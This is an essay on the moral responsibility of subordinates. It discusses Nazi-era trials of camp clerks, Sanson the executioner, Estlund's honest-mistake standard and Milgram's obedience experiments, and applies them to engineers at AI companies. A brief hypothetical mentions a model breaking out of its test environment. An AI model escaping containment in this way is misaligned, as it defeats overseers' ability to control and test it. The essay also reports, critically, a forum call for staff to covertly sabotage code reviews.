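If Stangneth is right, Eichmann is a bad example of an ordinary person absorbed by a bureaucracy, and we can learn little from his trial about how to treat one. Arendt's argument about cogs does not depend on his character, though. The trials of the camp clerks are a better test of it, because those defendants clearly held minor jobs.

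### "Someone else would have done it"

Suppose a gang that robs warehouses has five willing drivers, and one of them drives the van for a robbery. If he had refused, another would have driven, so he can truthfully say that refusing would not have saved the owner's goods. But he still drove the van, and the other drivers' willingness to do it reflects on them without changing what he did.

Someone who judges acts purely by their results could reply that a driver who made no difference is not to blame. This reply has the awkward consequence that Thompson pointed out, since each of the other drivers could say the same. Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to reject it, because if courts accepted the plea, every recruit would know in advance that he had an excuse, and gangs would find drivers more easily.

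The claim that someone else would have done the job is often less true than it sounds. A replacement may be slower or less skilled, or may also refuse. The Jerusalem judges found that Eichmann had "a fierce will to achieve the criminal objective", and a less determined official might well have deported fewer people. Arendt thought that no dictatorship could function if enough people withdrew their support, even without open resistance.

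The plea that someone else would have done the job is stronger when a person would suffer greatly for refusing. It is hard to demand that someone give up his life to save nobody, so being replaceable can strengthen an excuse of necessity that he already has. The plea is also stronger when the work is harmless in itself. Guarding the luggage of people on their way to a gas chamber is participation in murder, even if someone else would have done it. Writing code that makes an AI model more capable is objectionable, if at all, only because it increases a risk. If the code made no difference to the risk, there would be much less to object to. In this respect an AI engineer can make better use of the plea than a camp clerk could, provided that it is true in her case.

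German legal theory has used the replaceability of subordinates to increase the blame on their superiors. Claus Roxin's theory of crimes committed through an organized apparatus of power was partly inspired by the Eichmann case (Opinio Juris, *Eichmann Called Himself an Instrument*, 2016). In an organization whose members are interchangeable and carry out orders automatically, the person giving the orders can count on the result. Roxin therefore treats that person as committing the crime through the organization, which does not require blaming subordinates less. The theory is harder to apply to people in the middle, who command some and obey others, and a court in Argentina confined it to the leaders of the military junta.

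### Germany's demand for a specific act

For decades, West German courts were lenient even with senior camp staff. In 1957 a court in Bochum convicted the commandant of the Stutthof concentration camp only as an accessory to the murder of several hundred people, because it regarded the Nazi leaders as the real murderers.

In 1969 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, made it harder to prosecute minor staff. It ruled that not everyone who had worked in the extermination program at Auschwitz was responsible for everything that happened there. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a doctor who treated only the guards would be an accessory to murder, and so would a doctor who treated sick prisoners and saved their lives. Prosecutors came to believe they had to link a defendant to a particular killing, which was rarely possible for a guard or clerk. In 2024 the same court acknowledged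 that the ruling had contributed to a misguided approach to prosecution.

That approach changed with the trial of John Demjanjuk, a Ukrainian-born Soviet soldier whom the Germans had captured and trained as a guard. In 2011 a Munich court convicted him although no witness could describe anything specific he had done at the Sobibor camp. The court reasoned that Sobibor existed only to kill people, so anyone who guarded it had helped with the killing. His defense argued that he had been a prisoner himself and had no real choice. He died before his appeal was decided, so the conviction never became final.

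| Defendant | Job | Convicted of aiding | Sentence | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Demjanjuk | Guard at Sobibor | 28,060 murders | Five years (2011) | Died in 2012 with his appeal pending |
| Oskar Gröning | Bookkeeper at Auschwitz | 300,000 murders | Four years (2015) | Lost his appeal in 2016; died in 2018 before going to prison |
| Irmgard Furchner | Typist at Stutthof | 10,505 murders and five attempted murders | Two years, suspended (2022) | Lost her appeal in 2024 |

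### The bookkeeper at Auschwitz

The Federal Court of Justice ruled on the new approach in Oskar Gröning's case, in *Beihilfe zum Mord durch Dienst im Konzentrationslager Auschwitz* (2016). Gröning had volunteered for the SS in 1940 as a convinced Nazi and had asked to work in its pay offices because he did not want to fight. In 1942 the SS sent him to Auschwitz, where he sorted and recorded money taken from deportees and carried it to Berlin. He soon knew in detail how the killing worked. At his trial he accepted that he shared the moral guilt and left the judges to decide whether he was legally guilty.

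Between May and July 1944, 141 trains brought about 430,000 Jews from Hungary to Auschwitz, and the SS murdered at least 300,000 of them on arrival. On at least three days, Gröning stood on the railway ramp, in uniform and armed with a pistol, and guarded the luggage. Superiors at Auschwitz usually tolerated theft by SS men, but new arrivals who saw guards plundering their bags might have realized they were in danger, and the SS needed them to stay calm. Gröning's presence also discouraged them from resisting or trying to escape.

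Under German law, a person aids a crime if he furthers it or makes it easier, even if it would have happened without him. So Gröning could not have escaped conviction by proving that someone else would have guarded the bags.

This covered only the trains he had met. To convict him over the others, the judges reasoned that Nazi leaders could decide to murder Hungary's Jews, and do it within weeks, because they already had a camp full of dependable staff. The leaders did not need to know who Gröning was, only that someone obedient was doing each job, and by doing his he had helped to make the order possible. The cog defense relies on his having been a dependable part of a machine, and the judges counted that against him.

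The court based the defendant's guilt on particular duties connected with the killing and limited it to the murders of the Hungarian Jews. It did not say that working at Auschwitz was enough. It declined to decide how the case of the doctor in the 1969 ruling would have come out, so it is unclear how far its reasoning extends, for instance to a camp cook, who also helped to keep the staff at work.

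### The commandant's typist

Irmgard Furchner was further from the killing than Gröning. She had been a bank typist before she went to work for the Stutthof commandant in June 1943, aged 18, and she stayed until April 1945. LG Itzehoe (2022), a regional court in northern Germany, tried her under juvenile law because of her age when she worked there.

The Federal Court of Justice upheld the verdict in *Beihilfe zum Mord* (2024). At least 9,500 of the prisoners in the case died of hunger, cold, disease and exhaustion. The SS gassed another 1,000 at Stutthof, and five at Auschwitz after transporting them there. Furchner took down most of the commandant's official letters and typed them up. The office's correspondence included arrangements for the transports and orders for materials used in the gassings. The trial judges could not prove that she had typed any particular one of these letters,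 because none bore her initials, but they concluded that she must have handled many of them because she was the only shorthand typist.

The office windows overlooked the place where prisoners assembled and part of the path to the gas chamber. The judges thought she could not have worked there for almost two years without noticing the starving prisoners or the smell from the crematorium.

They found that she had helped in two ways. Her typing was practical help, because the SS ran the camp through paperwork. She had also given psychological help, because her work as a reliable subordinate encouraged the commandant and his adjutant to continue. Aussiedlerbote's *Federal Court of Justice reviews judgment against former concentration camp secretary* reports that her lawyers argued a civilian typist was not part of any chain of command. The court replied that it made no difference whether the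 helper was a guard or a civilian, or whether the camp was purely an extermination camp. It also said she did not need to have encouraged everyone involved, since helping one of the murderers was enough.

The idea of psychological help is the most questionable part of the judgment. Almost any competent employee makes a superior more confident that he can carry out his plans, so if reliability were enough, a great many people would be accessories. The judges limited the idea by pointing to Furchner's position at the center of the camp's administration, her close working relationship with the commandant and the length of her service.

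### When ordinary office work becomes a crime

Furchner's lawyers could also argue that typing letters is an ordinary job. German judges have developed rules for people whose normal work happens to help a criminal, and the 2024 judgment sets them out.

Work that looks ordinary still counts as aid if the helper knows that the criminal's activity is entirely criminal. The work does not count as aid if the activity is partly lawful and the helper contributes only to the lawful part. A helper who merely thinks a customer or employer might misuse the work can usually trust that this will not happen, unless the risk they recognize is so high that they are in effect choosing to assist someone plainly inclined to crime.

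Furchner fell under the first rule. The court held that those who ran Stutthof were engaged solely in crime and that she knew it, so it did not matter if some of her letters were about harmless supplies. It left open whether any work in a concentration camp could ever be neutral, which legal scholars dispute. Verfassungsblog's *Die Grenzen der „Neutralität“* (2024) describes the judgment as a contribution to the international debate about when outwardly neutral work becomes criminal assistance.

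These rules would protect nearly everyone at an AI company, because the business is lawful and most of the work would make sense even if nobody ever misused a model. The rule about suspected misuse is the most relevant. An engineer who makes a model better at programming can reasonably expect most customers to write ordinary software with it. That expectation would protect her much less if she were adapting the model for a customer and had strong reason to believe the customer was planning attacks on hospitals. The fear that a future model might escape human control does not fit the rules well, since there may be no criminal for the engineer to assist.

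### Too late and too low

The most common complaint about these trials is that they came far too late and reached the wrong people. Furchner was 99 when she lost her appeal, and Brüning (2025) expects the judgment to be the last by Germany's highest criminal court on Nazi crimes. Her former boss gave the orders that she typed, yet both were convicted as accessories. He was convicted in 1957 of helping to murder several hundred people, while she was convicted of helping to murder more than 10,000.

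Earlier courts were too lenient with the commandant, which makes the record of who was punished unfair, but it does not show that Furchner was innocent. The later sentences were also very light for the number of deaths. A light sentence is one way for judges to recognize how little authority a defendant had while still holding that the conduct was criminal. Four years may not be a sensible punishment for helping to kill 300,000 people, but perhaps no sentence could be.

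### What happened to people who refused

Many German defendants said they would have been killed if they had refused orders. German lawyers call this plea *Befehlsnotstand*, the necessity to obey orders. It excuses someone who carried out a criminal order because refusing would have put them in danger of death or physical injury. Demotion, prison or transfer to a punishment unit does not count.

The plea that refusing would have brought severe punishment often worked in West German trials in the 1950s and 1960s. Then the state office that investigates Nazi crimes searched the records for people whom the regime had severely punished for refusing to take part in the killings. It found no proven case. Commanders usually gave those who refused other duties or sent them to a fighting unit, sometimes at a lower rank. The historian Christopher Browning describes a reserve police battalion whose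 commander, before a massacre in the Polish village of Józefów in 1942, offered to excuse men who did not feel up to taking part. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at first, and he did not punish them.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the men could not have looked up these statistics, and they knew that German military courts executed thousands of soldiers for desertion and other offenses. German law has a separate category for people who wrongly believe they are in mortal danger. Second, the absence of known cases does not prove that refusing was always safe, particularly for a captured Soviet soldier like Demjanjuk.

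Neither point helped Gröning or Furchner. In Furchner's case the courts found no such necessity and held that she had recognized the criminal purpose of her orders. Gröning stayed because he did not want to go to the front, where he might well have died. But millions of other soldiers faced that danger, and he avoided it by helping to run a death camp.

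## The executioner of Paris: whether a job can license a wrong act

Oskar Gröning told his judges that he shared the moral guilt for Auschwitz. Someone who relies on role morality claims instead that his job permitted or even required the act, so he has nothing to feel guilty about. The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum tested this claim on the case of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, in the article *Professional Detachment* (1995) and the book *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000).

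Louis XVI appointed Sanson to a post that his family had held for about a century, and in January 1793 Sanson guillotined the king. Sanson went on to work for each faction that took power during the Revolution, often killing the people who had given him his previous orders, and nobody ever prosecuted him for it. He had no say over who died. But he could not plead ignorance, since he did the killing himself, and no law obliged him to take the job. His defense therefore depends almost entirely on the job itself.

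### Sanson's best defense

Applbaum presents the defense as an argument between Sanson and Louis-Sébastien Mercier, a Parisian writer who could not understand how Sanson lived with himself. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”* (2012), go through the argument step by step.

Mercier calls Sanson a paid killer. Sanson answers that doctors, lawyers and soldiers are also paid, and that his trade has its own strict standards. Mercier is unimpressed by standards that matter only to other executioners, so Sanson gives a reason that anyone can weigh. The court decides who dies, and the executioner carries it out. If he let his private opinion of a sentence interfere, he would "substitute arbitrariness for the rule of law".

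Mercier then objects that a man who kills for any government has no integrity. Sanson replies that he serves public order, which depends on only the state being allowed to kill. Without an executioner, he argues, mobs would do the killing. He says plenty of vengeful citizens were ready to kill Robespierre, but only Sanson could execute him. He adds that he would resign if the state became so unstable that carrying out its orders no longer kept the peace.

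His best argument is against refusing only some orders. If he spared the prisoners he thought innocent, he would be killing the rest partly because he had personally condemned them, and that would make him an assassin. He concludes that a person should judge the job as a whole and, having accepted it, do everything it requires. An engineer at a company could similarly argue that if she follows only the instructions she agrees with, her colleagues may treat the safety rules as optional too.

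### Where the defense fails

Mercier replies to this last argument that he is asking Sanson only to refuse some executions, not to kill people the court has spared. An executioner who refuses to kill after a sham trial still needs a verdict before he kills anyone, so following his conscience can only save lives and does not make him an assassin. The engineer is in the same position if she treats her own judgment as an extra check on her instructions, and not as a license to ignore the rules that protect other people.

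Applbaum concludes that institutions "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. He imagines a country, Badland, where people cheat and poison one another for their own advantage. In neighboring Roland, people have the same motives, but each appoints a trustee to pursue his interests and acts as trustee for someone else. The trustees do the same harm and are proud of their loyalty. It is hard to see how appointing trustees could make the harm acceptable. The trustees' promises don't justify it either, since a promise to wrong a third person has no moral force.

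A professional may also say that the job changes what the act is, so that a lawyer who misleads a jury is only advocating for her client. Applbaum replies that the ordinary description remains true, so Sanson was still killing people when he performed executions. A society can have good reasons to permit a practice that an individual has no good reason to engage in. For example, a free press will print some falsehoods, but this does not entitle a reporter to print something she knows to be false.

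Applbaum distinguishes Sanson from Eichmann. Sanson felt bound more by the standards of his profession than by the will of his superiors, and he could see what he was doing. An engineer who spends her day making a training run faster sees much less of where her work leads.

His book also distinguishes two claims that people easily confuse. "If I don't do it, someone else will" may be true, but it justifies little. The stronger claim, "If I don't do it, someone else will do it more viciously," would justify a lot, but he thinks it is rarely true. AI companies that call themselves careful builders rely on the stronger claim, so they need evidence that their rivals would do worse.

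### Luban's four-step test

The legal philosopher David Luban thinks a role can sometimes justify an act, provided a chain of reasons connects them. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), he considers lawyers who excuse harmful tactics by pointing to the adversary system, in which each side argues only its own case. He argues that the lawyer must show that the institution is good, that the institution needs the role, that the role needs the obligation, and that the obligation requires the act. On this view, a weakly justified institution cannot excuse a serious wrong. Luban thinks the adversary system has only a modest justification, roughly that it works about as well as the alternatives and would be disruptive to replace.

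Suppose an AI company believes that dangerous AI is coming whatever it does, and that careful builders should therefore lead the race. An engineer there runs the training of its next model, which is due to pause for nine days halfway through so the model can be tested for dangerous abilities. When a rival announces a launch, her director tells her to skip the pause.

| Step | What the engineer must show | Does it hold? |
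|---|---|---|
| Institution | The world is safer with this company in the lead | Disputed |
| Role | The company cannot lead without people who train models | Yes, if the company should lead |
| Obligation | Those people must usually carry out decisions they disagree with | Yes, for most decisions |
| Act | That obligation covers skipping the pause | Probably not |

The claim about the institution is hard to establish. It requires that the company be more careful than its rivals, and that this care do more good than any harm the company causes by speeding up the race. The racing model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives some reason to doubt the second condition. Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, an article about several resignations in February 2026, argued that Anthropic studies how models could go wrong more than almost anyone, yet pushes toward more powerful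 ones just as aggressively. That is a journalist's opinion, but a careful builder would have to disprove it.

The last step fails for a different reason. The company says it should lead because it takes precautions, and the pause is one of them. The director may answer that losing nine days could let someone reckless take the lead. This could be true, but the engineer would need reason to think that nine days will decide the race and that the lead protects people more than the test does. Without such reasons, the same answer would excuse skipping every test, and the company would no longer be a careful builder.

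Some people take jobs at AI companies without accepting the first step. A commenter in *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War* (2026), an online discussion, said the case for working at OpenAI had long been that it might build something more powerful than anything before it, and that helping this turn out well could be worth a great deal. This case did not rest on trust in the company. Another commenter replied that people who recommend such jobs should say so openly, because staff would need strong moral resistance. An engineer who reasons this way justifies her work by its results, not by her role, so she should be able to say what she has improved.

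### When a job's duties bind

Even if a role can't make wrong acts right, people who take jobs still owe something to their employers. The philosopher Michael Hardimon, as quoted by A. John Simmons, defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, "whose content is fixed by the function of the role". On the usual view, people acquire a job's obligations by signing on. For roles that people never chose, such as daughter or citizen, Hardimon asks whether the person would accept the role on reflection. That question is worth asking about jobs too, because people often sign on before they know what the work will become.

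If the function of a job determines its duties, an engineer has some duties her contract does not list, such as telling a colleague about a fault she has noticed. But she does not have to do whatever her manager wants. Simmons is more skeptical than Hardimon and holds that an institution's rules bind a person only if something outside the institution, such as a promise or a general moral duty, gives them force.

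### Estlund on honest mistakes

The strongest argument for obeying an order one believes to be wrong is based on how the order came about. The philosopher David Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), imagines a jailer named Jason who knows that a prisoner is innocent. The trial was fair and the jurors did their honest best but made a mistake. Jason could let the man escape without anyone knowing. Estlund thinks Jason ought to protest through the proper channels and, if that fails, keep the man in jail.

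Estlund calls this the honest mistake standard. The duty to obey comes from a procedure that makes a competent effort to get the right answer. To show that fairness is not enough, he replaces the trial with a vote in which citizens jail whomever they want out of the way. The vote is perfectly fair, since everyone has one vote, including the defendant. But Jason can no longer tell himself that someone else has looked into whether the defendant is guilty, because nobody has. On this view Sanson was wrong to obey, since many of his orders had nothing to do with whether the victims had broken a legitimate law.

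Under this standard, an order loses its authority if it is "not even close" to what justice would require on the facts as the authority sees them, or if the authority's view of the facts is too unreasonable. Estlund also leaves room for an exception when a jailer saw the crime himself and knows the convict did not do it. But he is stricter about resigning than most people would be. Jason may leave with due notice, but he may not quit on the spot to avoid an unjust order, because then every replacement could do the same and nobody would have to carry out the court's decision.

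Estlund extends the argument to an executioner and then to soldiers whose country fights an unjust war by honest mistake. The philosopher Jeff McMahan disagrees. He holds that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause act wrongly because their opponents have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, although ignorance or duress may excuse the soldiers. In a passage Estlund quotes, McMahan says that some acts, such as executing someone known to be innocent, are too objectionable to become permissible even if institutions that are "both just and important" demand them.

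Estlund answers that McMahan must either tell the jailer to ignore the verdict too or explain why only death makes a difference. This is a fair challenge, but McMahan could accept the first option or say that the wrong's severity matters by degrees. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) objects that Estlund does not adequately distinguish the seriously wrong orders that bind from those that don't. Estlund admits that "not even close" is vague.

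In a later article, *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) acknowledges that his view conflicts with some intuitions and argues that the alternatives have drawbacks too. He also concedes that no one should obey merely because of the structure of authority if obeying would contribute to the imminent collapse of civilization. Some AI staff fear a disaster on that scale, though as a risk rather than an imminent event. His concession still suggests that the more probable they think the disaster is, the less even a good procedure can oblige them to help.

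### A procedure that could earn obedience

No AI company meets Estlund's standard as he wrote it, because he ties it to democratic government. A state can claim authority over the public in whose name it acts, but a company has only some authority over its staff and none over the people its models might kill. His account is still a good guide to the more modest question of when an engineer has reason to accept a release decision she thinks is mistaken.

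The company would need a process that tries to find out whether the release is safe. A committee that weighed only revenue, launch dates and investors' reactions would be like the vote on whom to jail, even if it ran its meetings fairly.

The people deciding would also need to know what the staff know. Estlund's later article limits the question to cases where the authority has considered whatever relevant evidence the soldier has. An essay in Lacuna points out that soldiers have limited information and little time, which often gives them good reason to defer. At an AI company, the staff may know more than the people deciding. For example, a researcher who watched the model break out of a test environment knows something that a director who read a summary does not.

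Finally, someone would have to argue against the release, and staff would have to be free to object and get an answer. Estlund thinks adversarial debate is crucial, and his warning signs include deception and a large imbalance of power in favor of those eager for war. The comparable imbalance at an AI company is that executives and staff who own shares gain from a launch. An outside assessor with no stake in the launch and the power to stop it would help to correct this and give the public some protection. An engineer at a company with all these safeguards would still have no duty to follow a wildly wrong order, but she would have a much better reason to go along with an ordinary mistake.

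### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

In early 2026 OpenAI made a decision that some of its staff opposed, and the staff had to consider what they owed their employer. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". According to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026), Anthropic refused because it wanted assurances that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's departure.

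Earlier that afternoon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees at an all-hands meeting that a potential agreement was emerging, according to a source cited in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). Staff who learn of a deal a few hours beforehand have little chance to contest it. There may have been earlier discussions that reporters did not learn about, but the known facts fall well short of Estlund's standard.

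Altman spent part of the weekend defending the deal on X and admitted that "optics don't look good", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by 3 March he was calling the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and amending it. He promised that the contract would rule out "domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals". The change shows that objections had some effect, though after a public backlash and not through an internal procedure.

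Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, announced on Saturday 7 March that she was resigning, according to AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). *OpenAI robotics chief quits over Pentagon deal* (2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She called her decision a matter of "principle, not people" and expressed deep respect for Altman. Her complaint was partly about the procedure, which Estlund would have asked about. She was senior and could explain her reasons in public, but by leaving she gave up whatever influence she had over how OpenAI would carry out the contract.

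Altman had also asked whether people would prefer a democratically elected government or unelected private companies to have more power. This resembles Estlund's case for obeying the state, but it justifies less, because Estlund's soldiers have joined an army and are under its command. An elected government may have the authority to decide what its army does but no authority to make a private company supply it. Employees can accept the government's authority over its army and still think their company should have declined the contract.

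### The call to stop doing good work

In *OpenAI employees* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an engineer argued that OpenAI's staff were obliged to stop doing good work, though they did not have to quit. The engineer wrote that they should overlook bugs, skip reviews of AI-written code and ignore unplugged cables, and that they could easily find other jobs if OpenAI eventually fired them.

Most of the replies were hostile, even from people who disliked OpenAI. One commenter, who had protested outside its offices, said every contract contains an unwritten promise not to cheat the other side, and that staff who had lost faith in the company could leave. Another answered that employees agree to do certain work for pay, not to pursue whatever the chief executive thinks is good for the company. The engineer added that OpenAI's leaders had broken the bargain first, since people had joined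 an organization that promised to benefit humanity.

Hardimon's account lends this last point some support. If OpenAI's mission is the reason its staff owe it more than a waiter owes a restaurant, they owe the company less when it departs from that mission. But that would justify only openly withdrawing the extra effort, not deceiving colleagues who rely on a code review. Several commenters drew a similar line between sabotage and working to rule, a form of protest in which employees do only what their contracts require.

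The plan might also have made people less safe. One commenter predicted that only some staff would stop, which would make OpenAI's systems worse without slowing them down. Another thought anything that hampered the leading companies would delay dangerous AI. Neither offered evidence, but an engineer who ignores a bug usually can't tell whether it will delay a product or expose its users.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, adopted a code of ethics in 2018 that gives different advice. Under the code, members should do high-quality work and be honest, which rules out faking a software review. But the code warns that people can cause harm by carrying out their assigned duties, and members should report signs of danger. If their leaders do nothing, whistleblowing may be necessary. Members should challenge an unethical rule through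 existing channels before breaking it, and accept responsibility if they do break it.

The ACM code requires developers to frequently reassess any system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict, or not deploy it. An AI engineer could cite this provision when her manager tells her to skip a safety test, but it would give her little protection. A doctor or lawyer who refuses an improper instruction can point out that she might lose her license for obeying it, which gives her employer a reason to back down. A software engineer generally needs no license, and the most the ACM can do to members who break its code is expel them.

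## Milgram's obedience experiments: whether pressure excuses

An engineer who refuses an improper instruction usually has to tell her manager in person, and most people find that hard. Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale to see how far people would go before they refused. Defenders of subordinates often cite the results. If most ordinary people would hurt a stranger because a researcher told them to, it can seem unfair to blame the particular employees who did something similar at work.

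### The procedure

Milgram described the first version in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). He recruited 40 men from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, salesmen and engineers, for what he told them was a study of memory. He paid them $4.50, which they could keep whatever happened. Each man met an accomplice posing as a second volunteer, and a rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accomplice the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

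The teacher read out pairs of words and then tested the learner's memory of them. For each wrong answer he had to give an electric shock, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts and were labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", with only "XXX" at the top. The learner received no shocks, but the teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts and had good reason to think the machine worked. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and then stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

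If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies to give in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended with no penalty for him.

Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts. The other 14 stopped at 300 volts or soon afterwards. Yale psychology students who had read a description of the experiment expected about one person in a hundred to reach the end. Many of the men who obeyed were visibly distressed. They sweated, trembled and said they disapproved, but kept pressing the switches.

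### How the setup changed the result

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and the results varied enormously. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts against his original data sheets. These are the versions that matter most for the cog defense:

| Version | What happened | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The teacher heard the learner's cries from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
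| Same room | The learner sat close to the teacher | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Touch | The teacher held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter absent | The experimenter left and could be reached by phone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Rebel peers | Two other teachers, both accomplices, refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Subsidiary task | The participant read out the words while another teacher gave the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
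| Free choice | The teacher chose the level of each shock himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The free-choice result shows the participants were not looking for a chance to hurt someone. They gave severe shocks because the experimenter told them to, and many fewer did so once he left the room.

The subsidiary task is closest to most jobs in a large organization. Participants helped run the procedure but didn't press the shock switch, and almost all of them stayed to the end. In the version where peers rebelled, nine out of ten stopped, so the AI staff who dissented together in 2026 may have made it easier for colleagues to object.

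Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 versions in which reaching 450 volts counted as obeying, and found that 323 of 740 people (43.6 percent) had done so. Across these versions, most people did not obey, contrary to the popular summary, although the average depends on which versions Milgram happened to run. In their analysis, obedience depended most on whether the experimenter gave explicit directions and whether other teachers refused. Pressure from fellow teachers to go on had no clear effect.

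### Passing on the order

In an Australian study, *Level of Destructive Obedience as a Function of Transmitter and Executant Roles in the Milgram Obedience Paradigm* (1974), Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann divided the teacher's job in two. A "transmitter" passed on the order to give a shock, and an "executant" pressed the switch. The transmitters were about twice as likely as the executants to obey to the end. At an AI company, a team lead who tells others to shorten a safety test because an executive wants it shortened is a transmitter.

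The result is a problem for anyone who wants to excuse intermediaries because of the pressure on them. The transmitters took orders from the same kind of authority as the executants but were further from the harm. If distance explains the difference, they obeyed more readily because obeying was easier on their consciences, which does little to show that they were unable to refuse.

A more recent experiment supports the idea that distance matters. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) let volunteers order a real, mildly painful shock to another person in return for a small payment. The volunteers sometimes decided for themselves and sometimes only relayed the experimenter's order. Brain scans showed that regions associated with empathy responded about as weakly in both roles, and more weakly than in an earlier group who pressed the button themselves.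 Because the commanders weren't following orders, obedience can't explain their weaker response. In a second study, participants who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks, but this correlation doesn't prove that making people feel responsible would make them kinder.

### What later researchers changed

Ethics committees no longer allow researchers to repeat Milgram's full procedure. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger repeated part of it, stopping at 150 volts because most of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. In his main version, 70 percent of the 40 participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5 percent at the same stage of Milgram's equivalent. In another version, participants saw one person refuse to continue, where Milgram had used two. Miller notes in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)* that this did not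 significantly reduce obedience. One colleague's refusal may be too little to embolden others, though Burger's groups were too small to show this reliably.

*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a similar shortened experiment with 80 people in Poland. Half of them first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his material, which the researchers expected to make them more reluctant to punish him. In that group 31 of 40 went to 150 volts, the maximum in this experiment, compared with 36 of 40 in the usual setup. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the people who had done the teaching needed more prompting. In total, 67 of the 80 went to the maximum, although the researchers had told them at least three times that they could leave and keep their money. But the researchers had removed the learner's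 demand to be let out, so nobody had to override a refusal.

Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, his participants believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalyzed an unpublished study by one of his assistants. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave milder shocks on average than people who had doubts. If participants reported their beliefs accurately, the famous obedience rate overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. But they reported those beliefs afterwards, and some who obeyed may have exaggerated their doubts to excuse themselves.

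The archived recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his four set replies, so some participants resisted more pressure than Milgram's published account suggests. Lönnqvist argues in *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, and that his teaching film emphasized the most dramatic cases. He accepts that the experiments demonstrate the influence of situations but objects to treating them as a verdict on human nature. A lawyer or philosopher who cites them to argue that "anyone would have done it" is treating them that way.

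### Feeling less responsible

People who say they were only following orders may be describing how it felt. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested this without deceiving anyone in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*. Pairs of women took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could press a key to earn five pence and either take the same sum from the victim or give her a painful shock. In some rounds the agent chose freely, and in others the experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do.

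Each key press also produced a tone after a short delay, and the women estimated the delay. People tend to perceive the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they act voluntarily, so psychologists use these estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of control. The average estimate was 370 milliseconds when the women chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. In a second experiment, 20 women rated their responsibility at 87 percent for free choices and 35 percent for ordered actions. The researchers concluded that a loss of the feeling of control can be real and not just something people claim later to avoid punishment.

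This does not show that people under orders are less responsible. A driver who has had three drinks may feel completely in control of the car, but that feeling is no evidence that he is. The effect also appeared whether or not the order was to cause harm, which suggests that being told what to do, as most employees are every day, is enough to produce it. Moreover, agents in the first experiment freely chose to shock someone for five pence in about half of the rounds, roughly as often as the experimenter ordered them to.

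Caspar and colleagues say that their finding does not make "Nuremberg-type defenses" legitimate. They suggest instead that the law could pay more attention to the people who give orders. But according to *Only giving orders*, a later study of the same effect, the sense of agency also seems to fall in people who command others. If feeling less in control were an excuse, both the executive who shortened a safety test and the engineer who carried out his decision could use it.

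### From pressure to excuse

The philosophers John Doris and Dominic Murphy made a well-known argument for excusing people because of their situation in *From My Lai to Abu Ghraib* (2007). They wrote about American soldiers who massacred Vietnamese villagers in 1968 and guards who abused prisoners in Iraq in 2003. They argued that a person is responsible only if he can recognize what morality requires and act on it, and that war damages this ability through fear, exhaustion and grief. Military training and culture can weaken it before the fighting starts. They concluded that soldiers who commit atrocities typically have an excuse, though they did not defend what the soldiers did.

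Someone could argue similarly about Milgram's participants. Whether a man went to 450 volts depended heavily on which version of the experiment he was in, and he did not choose the version. A man who gave every shock in the baseline would probably have stopped if he had been in the version where his peers refused to continue, so blaming him seems to punish him for bad luck.

One reply is that a failing can be common and still be blameworthy. Suppose 25 of 40 drivers who scrape a parked car at night drive off without leaving a note. The temptation is evidently strong, but each driver still owes the owner for the damage. A high rate does give critics reason for humility, since many of them would have driven off too. It also adds to the blame of anyone who deliberately creates such a situation, like an executive who has staff approve releases one at a time in private meetings with him.

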